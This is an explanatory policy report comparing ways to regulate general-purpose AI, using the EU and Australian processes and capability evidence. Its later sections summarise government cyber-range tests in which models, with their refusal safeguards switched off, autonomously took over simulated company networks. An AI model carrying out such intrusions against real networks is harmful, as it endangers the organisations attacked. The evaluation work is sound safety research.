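# Comparing Regulatory Options for General-Purpose AI Against Evidence on Its Capabilities

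## What is being compared, and why it is difficult

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can do many different tasks, including tasks their makers did not plan for. Governments that want to regulate it can adapt existing laws, pass new laws written for AI, or rely on voluntary rules. Analysts compare these options against evidence of what AI systems can do. Australia faced this choice in 2025. The year before, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) had proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", including risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. It listed ways of enacting them that ranged from amending existing laws to passing an Australian AI act. By August 2025 the governing party was split and ministers were backing away from an act, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing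 away from its AI regulation plans* (2025). In December the government chose to use existing law. Seven months later the prime minister reopened the question by announcing plans for AI standards, with a bill due in parliament early in 2027, according to *Australian AI regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Lander & Rogers.

Legal definitions of general-purpose AI differ more in wording than in substance. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker brings it to market. The Australian proposal used a similar definition. Both define a model, which is the trained mathematical core. A system is the model plus whatever is added to make it useful. For example, GPT-4 is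 a model and the ChatGPT app is a system. Regulators care about the difference because one company often trains the model and another builds the product.

Older AI rules developed around task-specific tools, such as a program that scores loan applicants. Developers train such a tool to predict one thing, and evaluators can check its predictions against cases where they know the answer. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models give regulators no single task to check. The same model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and debug code, each with its own risks, and these uses share only technical properties such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Legislators like to use such a property as a regulatory trigger, the measurable condition that brings a model or developer under a rule, because it is easy to define. But it is often a poor proxy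 for harm, so Wang and colleagues want the law to target uses and impacts. The Australian department also started from the models' generality but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It proposed applying guardrails to every general-purpose model because nobody can foresee all the risks of one. Much of the argument over regulatory options is about whether to regulate particular uses or the models themselves.

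A regulatory option is any course of action open to a government, including leaving the law as it is. Capability evidence is the test results, trials, incidents and trends that show what AI systems can do now or may soon do. Examples include benchmark scores and documented cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI.

### The options

The least disruptive course is to leave AI to the regulators who already oversee medicines, aviation or banking. Australia took this course in its National AI Plan of December 2025. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, agencies keep responsibility for AI harms in their own fields, and a new AI Safety Institute monitors and tests AI systems and advises the agencies. This approach relies on technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct or harm without naming a technology. A ban on discriminating against job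 applicants, for instance, applies whether an employer sifts the applications by hand or with software. The department's own 2024 paper had warned that some regulators would lack the money, technical skill or inclination to act, and that many existing laws bind the businesses that use AI rather than the companies that develop it.

Framework legislation is a middle option between existing law and a new AI act. Parliament passes one law with common definitions and duties, which bind nobody until other laws refer to them. The department cites an existing law outside AI, Australia's Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which sets out standard monitoring, investigation and enforcement powers for regulators to use under other acts. An AI version would give every regulator the same definition of a high-risk use, but each would still have only its own powers and penalties, so regulators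 might still be unable to act against developers.

A stand-alone AI act binds companies directly and can apply to developers before their products go on sale. The EU's act, signed in June 2024, sorts AI by risk, bans some systems and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. An AI Office in the European Commission and national authorities enforce it. A stand-alone act may duplicate existing law, and setting up a regulator takes time and money.

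California has taken a much narrower approach, based on transparency. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models, to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that developers don't have to hire an outside auditor but must disclose whether they did.

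Licensing would go further, since a developer would need permission before releasing a model. OpenAI advocated it in 2023. Pre-release testing is weaker, because government evaluators examine a model before its release but may have no power to stop it. Both checks matter most for open-weight models, because once a developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run or modify, nobody can recall the copies. The United States tests models by agreement with developers. According to CSIS, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and an executive order of June 2026 kept pre-release access voluntary. In the same month, though, the government used export controls, which are compulsory, to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

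The last option is voluntary standards. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, leading AI companies promised to write and publish safety frameworks, but they face no legal penalty for breaking that promise. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on.

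These families overlap. SB 53, for example, requires much of what companies had already promised to do. Content and legal form also vary independently. Each legal option in the Australian proposal was meant to impose the same ten guardrails. Comparing "an AI act" with "existing law" without specifying what each would require is therefore only a comparison of labels. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the phrase "AI legislation", which the media apply to laws on deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI alike.

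### Slow laws, fast technology, few results

People usually compare policies by looking at what happened where governments tried them. This mostly fails for general-purpose AI, and the main reason is timing.

The EU began the procedure for its AI Act in 2021 and finished it in 2024. In 2023, lawmakers had to rush to add rules for generative models because ChatGPT had appeared since the procedure began. The act gave makers of general-purpose models twelve months to comply and allowed thirty-six months for high-risk systems. Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended before the 2025 election. Australia's bill is expected more than two years after the initial proposal, with a full reversal of course in between.

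AI capabilities keep advancing while legislators draft and debate a bill. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By the end of 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and an American administration hostile to AI regulation briefly explored a government review of models before release. A bill drafted around the programming agents of early 2025 would have described much less capable systems than those available by the final vote.

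Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, harm may occur first. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

AI laws are numerous and varied, but most have not been in force long enough to provide a useful natural experiment. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Australian and global AI regulation* cites a count of more than 200 AI-related laws enacted worldwide by the end of 2024, and Curl and Rozenshtein report that American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, sorted the OECD's members by their AI law. Places with broad AI-specific laws made up about 35% of the group's GDP, and places that had passed none made up about 49%. Colorado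 legislators passed a law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 but later postponed it to at least June 2026, so Curl and Rozenshtein, writing in March 2026, could not report its effects.

The laws that passed are also an unrepresentative sample of those proposed. CSIS found that the most demanding American state proposals failed, while lighter ones, close to what the industry already did, became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Even a decade of measurement in the American states would therefore yield results mainly for mild rules.

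Studies of older technology laws offer a partial substitute. The Productivity Commission draws on studies of the EU's data protection regulation, which came into force in 2018, including one that found a 24% fall in technology venture investment relative to the United States. These economic studies appeared two to six years after the regulation took effect, and the Commission concedes that most of them capture only short-term effects. They also measure what the rules cost businesses, with little on what people gained in privacy. They are a reason to take compliance costs seriously, but they cannot settle how an AI law would perform.

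The remaining method is structured judgement, in which people with relevant knowledge answer fixed questions about defined options, following a procedure that others can inspect and repeat. It provides weaker evidence than measurement but is much better than relying on a minister's intuition.

### Four kinds of assessment

Analysts do this in four main ways, and each answers a different question.

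| Assessment | Question | What people examine | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap analysis | Does existing law already cover the harm that AI adds? | One use of AI at a time, against the laws that apply to it | A list of gaps and possible repairs |
| Expert stress test | Would current measures hold? | One specified threat at a time | Estimates of likelihood and severity, and adequacy ratings |
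| Expert panel | Which measures look best? | A list of candidate measures | Scores or a ranking, with the spread of opinion |
| Scenario test | Which options survive different futures? | Each option in each described future | Options that hold up throughout, and the conditions that break the others |

An adequacy rating is an expert's judgement of whether current measures are enough to deal with a given threat.

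People do confuse reviewing existing laws for gaps with checking whether current measures cover particular threats. When the Productivity Commission called for gap analyses ahead of any AI act, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) presented the AI Legislation Stress Test as the answer. But the test, in which 64 experts judged current measures against five threats, addressed a different, though related, question. Reviewers can correctly find the law on medical devices largely sound, while experts who start from a threat, such as AI help with building a biological weapon, correctly find that no regulator is responsible for it. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), written by the people behind the stress test, accepts that existing regulation can work in its own area, calling the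 current medical regulator best placed to handle AI in medical devices.

Neither exercise tells a government what to do about a gap it finds. Expert panels address that question, often through a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. A panel's weakness is that its members may have different futures in mind when they rate the measures. A scenario test makes those futures explicit. A scenario describes a possible future and is not a prediction. For AI, the obvious set comes from Bengio and colleagues, who think it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. A robust option does acceptably well in every scenario considered, even if it is best in none. Analysts also look at regret, which is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best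 option for that scenario.

Whichever kind they choose, analysts work in the same order. They first set out the options in enough detail that two readers would picture the same law, the criteria for judging them, and the baseline, which is what would happen without the new measure. Next they collect evidence on capabilities and turn it into assumptions specific enough to be proved wrong. Then they test the options. They interpret the results last, because a rating or ranking can be understood only in light of the options, criteria and assumptions behind it. Analysts who pick their criteria after seeing the results can get almost any answer they like. Australia did not follow this order. The department drafted its ten guardrails while government reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law, funded in that year's budget, were still under way. It had submissions that pointed to gaps in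 the law, but no use-by-use account of how far existing law already did what the guardrails were meant to do.

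## Choosing the options, the baseline and the criteria

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, did much of this groundwork before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its officials wrote an impact assessment, a comparison of possible laws made before the Commission chooses one. The Commission's own quality-control panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, considered the draft in December 2020 and rejected it. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the officials had described the legal form of each option but too little of its content, and had omitted some options and discarded others without explaining why. The board approved a rewritten version early in 2021.

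### Options specific enough to fail

An option is specific enough when a critic can say how it might fail. "Strengthen existing law" is too vague, because almost any outcome is compatible with it. A more specific option would allow the medicines regulator, from July 2027, to demand safety test results from the developer of any general-purpose model that hospitals use, and to fine a developer that refuses. A critic could object that the developer might be abroad and ignore the demand, that the regulator might employ nobody who can interpret the results, or that the tests might have little to do with how doctors use the model.

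An option is open to that kind of criticism only if it states whom it binds, what brings them under it, what they must do, who checks compliance, what the penalty is and when the duties start. Writing this down often exposes a problem immediately. For example, a duty to withdraw a dangerous model within three days achieves little if the model is open-weight.

Every list of options should include doing nothing, even when nobody in government favours it. Without it, the comparison can show which new law is best but not whether any of them is worth having. "Relying on existing law" is a different option. Australia's version includes an AI Safety Institute and reviews that may lead to amendments, so it has its own costs and should be listed separately.

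In the rewritten version, the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), officials compared five options with a baseline of no AI-specific EU law.

| Option | What it would require | Estimated maximum compliance cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Developers who want an EU label for trustworthy AI meet its conditions | €0 to €3 billion, depending on take-up |
| 2. Sector by sector | New or amended laws for particular uses as problems appear | No estimate |
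| 3. One law for high-risk uses | Duties on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy for listed uses, and bans on a few practices | €100 million to €500 million |
| 3+. The same, plus codes of conduct | As option 3, with voluntary codes for all other AI | As option 3, rising to €3 billion if every developer joins a code with the same duties |
| 4. One law for all AI | The duties of option 3 for every AI system | About €3 billion |

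The Commission preferred option 3+. The list usefully includes an option 4 that imposes the same duties as option 3 on more systems, so comparing the two isolates the question of how much AI the law should cover. If option 4 had also imposed heavier duties, nobody could have told whether its cost came from the wider coverage or the heavier duties.

### A baseline that moves

The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the manual its officials use for impact assessments, defines the baseline as a scenario with no change in policy. This baseline is a projection that includes the laws already in force and expected economic and technological change. In the manual's example, a rule makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient. If people drive as much as before, emissions fall by about 10%. If they drive 20% more, emissions rise by about 8%, but are still about 10% lower than they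 would have been without the rule. An official who only compared emissions before and after the rule would wrongly conclude that it hadn't helped.

This mistake is even easier to make with AI, whose capabilities and use are growing much faster than road traffic. Frauds and cyberattacks that rely on AI may well become more common after a good law takes effect. Judging the law means comparing their number with how many there would have been without it, which nobody can estimate without an explicit assumption about how AI will progress.

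The baseline should also include other governments' laws, because only costs and benefits beyond business as usual count. If Australia demanded the safety framework that California already requires of frontier developers, the companies would spend little extra and Australians would gain little extra protection. An analyst who ignored the Californian law would overstate both the cost and the benefit.

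Pending bills are harder to handle. An analyst working before Australia's AI bill reaches parliament has to decide whether to include it in the baseline. The EU manual lets officials include proposals that legislators have not yet adopted, and suggests alternative baselines where other initiatives matter. It seems sensible to run the comparison both with and without the bill.

Costs and benefits should be measured against the same baseline, but the Commission did not do this in 2021. Officials assumed that reviews of the rules on machinery and product safety would continue, that industry codes would spread, and that the EU's AI market would reach between €32 billion and €66 billion by 2025. They also expected national governments to pass their own AI laws if the EU did not, and they counted preventing that patchwork as a benefit of the EU law. But they left the national laws out when they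 calculated compliance costs. If those laws would have passed without the EU law, companies would have faced similar or higher costs anyway, so the EU law added less cost than estimated. The Commission acknowledged this in a sentence but didn't adjust the figures.

### Six criteria, and how to avoid counting one thing twice

Assessments of AI rules mostly use some version of six criteria. Risk reduction is how much less harm occurs than in the baseline over a stated period. Feasibility is whether parliament can pass the measure and a regulator can run it with the staff and money it can realistically get. Compliance cost is what businesses and others spend because of the rule. The EU manual divides it into the cost of changing products or practices, the cost of paperwork, and fees, and treats indirect losses, such as investment that never happens, separately. Speed is the time from the decision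 until the duties bind anyone. Enforceability is whether an authority can detect a breach and act on it. Adaptability depends on who can change the rule when the technology changes, and how quickly. A regulator may be able to update a list within months, without waiting for a new act.

Several of these criteria overlap, and the overlap between risk reduction and speed distorts the comparison most. Suppose a harm would otherwise stay steady for five years. A law that takes three years to arrive and then cuts the harm by 40% reduces it by 16% over the whole period. A regulator's order that takes one year and then cuts the harm by 20% also reduces it by 16%. The law's figure already reflects its late start, so an analyst who also gives it a low mark for speed counts the delay twice. The analyst can avoid this by defining risk reduction as the effect once the rule is in force and scoring speed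 separately, or by measuring risk reduction over the full period and dropping speed as a criterion. Enforceability raises the same difficulty, because a rule that nobody can enforce reduces little risk.

In 2021 the Commission judged the options on effectiveness (split into four objectives), efficiency, coherence with other EU policy, and proportionality. It rated Option 4, the law for all AI, "much more effective" than the baseline at making AI safe and at improving enforcement. Option 4 rated above every other option on safety, and none matched its rating on enforcement. Officials then counted its cost against it three times, in versions of the same argument. Under the objective of a single European market, they argued that higher costs would mean fewer AI products. Under efficiency, they judged that the costs outweighed the added trust. Under proportionality, they called the burden excessive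 for its small additional benefit.

Option 4 might have been rejected even if this objection had been counted only once, because the option would have cost between six and thirty times as much as option 3 to cover mostly low-risk systems. But counting the objection more than once will make readers who skim the ratings think there are more objections than there are.

Neither speed nor adaptability was a separate criterion, and the omission of adaptability soon mattered. Officials mentioned both in passing, for instance when they warned that sector-by-sector laws would come late.

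### What the 2021 list left out

The preferred option was to certify each high-risk system for "a specific intended purpose", so that assessors could check its performance at that task. This followed EU product law, under which an assessor can test a lift or a pacemaker because its purpose is known. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) explains that general-purpose models could have escaped enforcement because they have no such purpose, so legislators had to add rules for them before adopting the act.

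The assessment shows that the officials did not expect this. They classed chatbots as not high-risk and proposed little more than telling people they were dealing with a machine. Their cost model assumed that an average AI system took about €170,000 to develop, which suits a custom program for one company but not the training of a frontier model. The 2021 assessment gave legislators no costed options when they had to decide what the makers of such models should do.

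The officials can fairly be criticised for choosing five options that were less varied than they looked, though not for failing to predict ChatGPT. The options ranged from voluntary to compulsory and from covering a few uses to covering all of them, but they all regulated AI systems and the companies that supplied or used them. None set duties for a model on which other companies build. One option allowed the EU to add new uses to the high-risk list, but this could not deal with a model that had no particular use.

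Analysts can reduce this danger by writing down what all their options have in common, because the comparison cannot test an assumption they all share. They can also say in advance what evidence would reopen the list. In 2021, a reasonable condition would have been that a single model performs well at tasks in several regulated sectors. They should also keep a record of rejected alternatives, so that legislators who later change their minds have a starting point. The Commission did this after its board complained, and the published assessment lists, among others, the idea of letting each developer decide whether its own system was high-risk.

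### Evidence on what rules cost

Before a law exists, analysts must estimate its cost from assumptions. The Commission drew on a supporting study that estimated how many hours each duty would take and priced them at average wages. For an average system, this gave €2,763 for duties on data, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for providing information, or nearly €11,000 in total. Officials subtracted about a third for work that companies would do anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4–5% of the €170,000 development cost. Applying that percentage to all the AI investment they expected in 2025, up to €65 billion, gave about €3 billion. They then assumed that 5% to 15% of systems would count as high-risk, which reduced the estimated total cost to between €100 million and €500 million.

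The total depends mostly on the last assumption, which the European Commission admitted it could not make precise until legislators settled the list of high-risk uses. The total also excludes the cost of certification and the cost of human oversight, which the Commission put at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the user of a system that needs it. The Commission's scrutiny board approved the draft but complained that officials had not clearly justified their cost levels or given sources. The published version does name the supporting study. The draft described the value of fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable", so the verdict on efficiency compared a rough estimate of costs with a judgement about benefits.

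Researchers can observe a law's effects once it is in force. The nearest precedent is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the Productivity Commission cites other research on it besides the venture investment study. In one survey, companies with at least 5,000 employees reported spending an average of over US$3 million to comply. Another survey found that the burden was proportionally heavier on small firms. Other researchers found that European firms stored 26% less data relative to American ones, that profits at data-intensive firms fell by 1.9 percentage points, and that the number of new apps entering the global market halved.

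These results are hard to interpret. Many American companies also had to follow the regulation, so a comparison between Europe and the United States may understate its effect. Changes in market concentration may account for some of the apparent damage, although the Productivity Commission doubts that they explain all of it. The data regulation reaches almost any organisation that handles personal data, so its effects are a fair warning about a broad AI act covering thousands of businesses, but much weaker evidence about a rule for a handful of frontier developers.

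Interviews can show how costs arise, though not how large they are. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, report on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups about the AI Act. Companies complained of documenting the same thing under several laws, and some interviewees described firms avoiding high-risk products altogether. A wage-based cost model would miss this avoidance, because a company that abandons a product spends nothing on compliance. The researchers chose participants for their range of views, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave them access to its networks. The findings are therefore a good guide to which questions a cost survey should include, but they can't show how common each problem is.

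Ministers are more likely to hear the Productivity Commission's much larger estimate, that AI could add about A$116 billion to Australia's output over the next decade. The Commission started from published forecasts that AI would raise multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 0.5% to 13% over ten years. After examining their assumptions, it judged a gain above 2.3% likely. It calculated that a 2.3% gain would raise labour productivity by about 4.3%, adding A$116 billion at current levels of population, employment and working hours. It calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. A 0.5% gain would add A$26 billion.

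The Productivity Commission's A$116 billion is an estimate of what AI as a whole might be worth to Australia. The cost of a rule is only the part of that gain it prevents or delays, plus what companies spend on complying. Counting the full A$116 billion as the cost of an AI act assumes that the act would prevent all of the gain. If a rule prevented 1% of it, Australia would lose A$1.16 billion, and at 10% it would lose A$11.6 billion. The estimate doesn't show which percentage is right for any particular rule. The percentage could be negative, since the Commission also argues that consistent and reliable regulation can build trust and make businesses more willing to adopt AI.

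### Adding up the scores

In 2021 the European Commission rated its options with plus signs and told readers to compare the ratings only within each criterion. This avoided false precision. But the Commission still traded protection against cost when it preferred option 3+ to option 4, and it never stated how much weight it gave each. Weighted scoring makes the weights explicit. The analyst scores each option on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, and adds up the results.

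The following example uses the three legal routes in the Australian proposal of 2024 as options, with invented marks out of ten. A high mark for low cost means the option is cheap, and risk reduction here means the effect on risk once the rules are in force.

| | Risk reduction | Low cost | Speed | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5.3 | **5.8** |
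| Framework law | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| AI act | 8 | 3 | 3 | **5.5** | 5.0 |

With the first weights, existing law scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.3, and the AI act narrowly comes first. Moving a tenth of the total weight from risk reduction to cost puts existing law first and the AI act last. A point of risk reduction is worth about 1.7 points of cost under the first weights and one point under the second. The facts about AI and the law are the same in both columns, so choosing between the weights is a political decision, and people disagree about it. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) reports that in the EU's consultation, industry and public authorities accepted limiting compulsory duties to high-risk AI, while citizens and civil society were more likely to object.

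The EU manual suggests starting with equal weights for each broad dimension and departing from them only for stated reasons. That default is reasonable but not neutral. Equal weights here would give existing law 6.0, framework law 5.3 and the AI act 4.7, largely because options that do less score better on two of the three criteria. Adding a fourth criterion such as "low administrative burden" would favour those options further without adding a new consideration.

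This is why a weighted score needs a sensitivity check, which tests whether reasonable changes to the inputs alter the ranking. The check should first report the weight at which the top option changes. If speed keeps its weight of 0.2, the AI act leads when risk reduction has a weight above 0.48, and existing law leads below that. The check should also report the smallest change in a mark that would change the top option. With the first set of weights, lowering the AI act's mark for risk reduction, which is a matter of judgement, from 8 to 7 moves the act from first place to last.

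Next, the analyst should remove each criterion in turn. Under the second set of weights, removing speed and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one produces a three-way tie at 5.5, so existing law's whole lead came from speed. If the experts had already allowed for the AI act's late start when they scored risk reduction, that lead would come from counting the delay twice.

The manual also recommends changing all the weights at once. If every possible combination is equally likely, existing law comes first in about 72% of them and the AI act in about 28%. Framework law never comes first outright, though it may still appeal to a government that wants to limit its regret. The 72% depends on which criteria the analyst chose and how many of them favour cheap, quick measures, so it is not the probability that existing law is the better policy. The tipping point is more useful to a minister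 because it shows that the choice depends on whether reducing risk should count for about half of the decision, which is a question a politician can answer and defend.

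## Turning capability evidence into assumptions that can be tested

In the weighted example, changing one mark for risk reduction moved the AI act from first place to last. That mark depends on beliefs about what AI can do, who will use it and how fast it will change. Analysts should state those beliefs so that evidence could prove them wrong. For example, "No AI model can take over a company network without an expert's help" is specific enough to test, while "AI is making cyberattacks easier" is too vague. A British government test in April 2026 showed the first claim to be false for poorly defended networks.

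*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar method, borrowed from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the path from a capability to a harm and record the evidence and assumptions along the way. If an assumption about a system's behaviour or safeguards is wrong, the whole assessment may be invalid, and the paper criticises current assessments for often leaving such assumptions unstated.

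### What each kind of evidence supports

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. They are good for comparing models, but they mostly test skills one at a time and become less useful over time. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking skill. noze's article *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with software vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may have been harder, or the model may have seen the older ones in training. Either way, the original benchmark could no longer show whether the next model was better, and it would be a serious mistake to read the 100% as complete mastery of hacking.

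Another measure is the length of the tasks a model can finish, counted in the time a human would need. The resulting trends are easy to extend into the future, sometimes further than they should be. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months on this kind of measure. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over three years, the time the EU took to pass its AI Act, task length would grow about 23-fold at the first rate and about 200-fold at the second, though neither figure is a forecast of harm.

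A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish. It provides better evidence than most benchmarks because real attackers also have to chain many steps and recover when one fails. But the result depends heavily on how well the testers defended the network and what they gave the model at the start.

Benchmarks and ranges usually test a model working alone. Researchers can test whether AI helps people by giving some novices an AI model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then comparing how far each group gets. This matters most for biological weapons, where the fear is that AI could replace years of training. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing such weapons. Failure to rule out that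 help can justify a precaution, but it is much weaker support for the claim that AI has made these weapons easy to build. An analyst should record whether a proposed law relies on that claim or only on the possibility that AI helps novices.

Incident reports are the most direct evidence of harm, but they come late and often without numbers. Reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, show both problems. In September 2026, software companies were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Officials still had not seen one in early November (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since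 September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The rise had therefore probably begun before officials could see it. Martin gives no figure for the rise, so it is hard to use in calculations.

The remaining kind of evidence is expert forecasts, whose record is mixed enough to need its own discussion below.

### From a test result to an assumption

The AI Security Institute's April 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can illustrate the steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model averaged 16.

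With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The test does show that the model can sometimes succeed, which may be enough for an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 83%. Against a real company, though, the first failure might alert the defenders.

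The assumption therefore has to include the test conditions too. The institute gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. The task was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the network lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. But the institute also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos was still improving as it approached the cap. The testers concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. They could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

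Next, the analyst has to ask who could use the capability. In April very few people could, because Anthropic had restricted the model, and how long that would last depended on its competitors. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that by June sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The sceptics saw this as a reason to worry less about Mythos, but it may give a regulator reason to worry more, since one company's restrictions achieve little if a rival sells an equally capable model.

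The hardest step is estimating how much harm the capability adds to the baseline. Criminals broke into weakly defended networks long before AI could help them. AI might lead to more attacks, or enable attacks by people who previously couldn't carry them out, but a test on a cyber range with no human attackers measures neither effect. Where there is little history to go on, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as powers of ten, and a more precise estimate is probably unfounded.

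The analyst then identifies which part of a law depends on the assumption. A requirement that companies secure their networks depends on ordinary precautions still working. Pre-release testing depends on evaluators finding a danger before the public can use the model. Criminal penalties depend on the police being able to catch the attacker. One test result may undermine the case for one of these laws without affecting the case for the others.

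An assumption written in April 2026 could have read: "The best models can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help, but not a hardened one. This expires in October 2026, or as soon as a model takes over a hardened test range that has no weakness planted by the testers." The expiry date requires a review even if no model has done this by October, and the condition brings the review forward if one does.

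### The cyber evidence from August 2025 to December 2026

In August 2025, when Australian ministers were backing away from an AI act, it was still reasonable to assume that AI could speed up parts of an attack but that a human expert had to put them together. According to the institute, no model had completed an expert-level hacking exercise before April 2025, and these exercises test one skill at a time. When the institute later ran older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on The Last Ones, none finished it, although it gave those two only a tenth as many tokens as Mythos. By April 2026 Mythos was succeeding at expert-level exercises 73% of the time, and its three complete attacks had overturned the assumption.

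The replacement assumption, that hardened networks were still safe from a model working alone, held up in an outside test in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that OpenAI's new model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports results from a cyber range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute built the range with a security firm, without planting a way in, and the NCSC helped review its design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models received only an objective. They had to gain control of the company's research systems by recovering an encoded form of an administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6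 Astra in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models invented techniques and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The test conditions limit what follows from this. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. Zorz reports that the institute had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked poorly in the simulation, and that the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

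The testers also misconfigured the router, which let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The next version of the range will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

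The table shows how an analyst could have recorded all this. The wording of the assumptions is invented, but the results are real.

| Written in | Assumption | What would overturn it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI helps with single steps of an attack, and a human expert must connect them | A model completes a whole simulated attack alone | Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026 |
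| April 2026 | A model can take over a weakly defended network alone, but not a hardened one | A model takes over a hardened range with no planted way in | Two models did so by December 2026, with an accidental head start |
| December 2026 | Without safeguards, a model with a foothold can take over a small hardened network that nobody is watching, but has not shown that it can break in from outside or evade active defenders | A model succeeds from outside, or against defenders who respond | Not yet known |

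Irregular and the AI Security Institute both tested GPT-6 Astra, and their results may be compatible even though they look contradictory. The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", and the router error made Zero Energy easier than its designers intended. An overturning condition has to specify which defences count, or people will argue about whether it has been met. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, scoring 52% against 51%. The lack of active defenders in Zero Energy is therefore a serious limitation, because a model that breaks in easily but is poor at avoiding detection is much less dangerous to a company with a good security team.

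### Which regulatory assumptions changed

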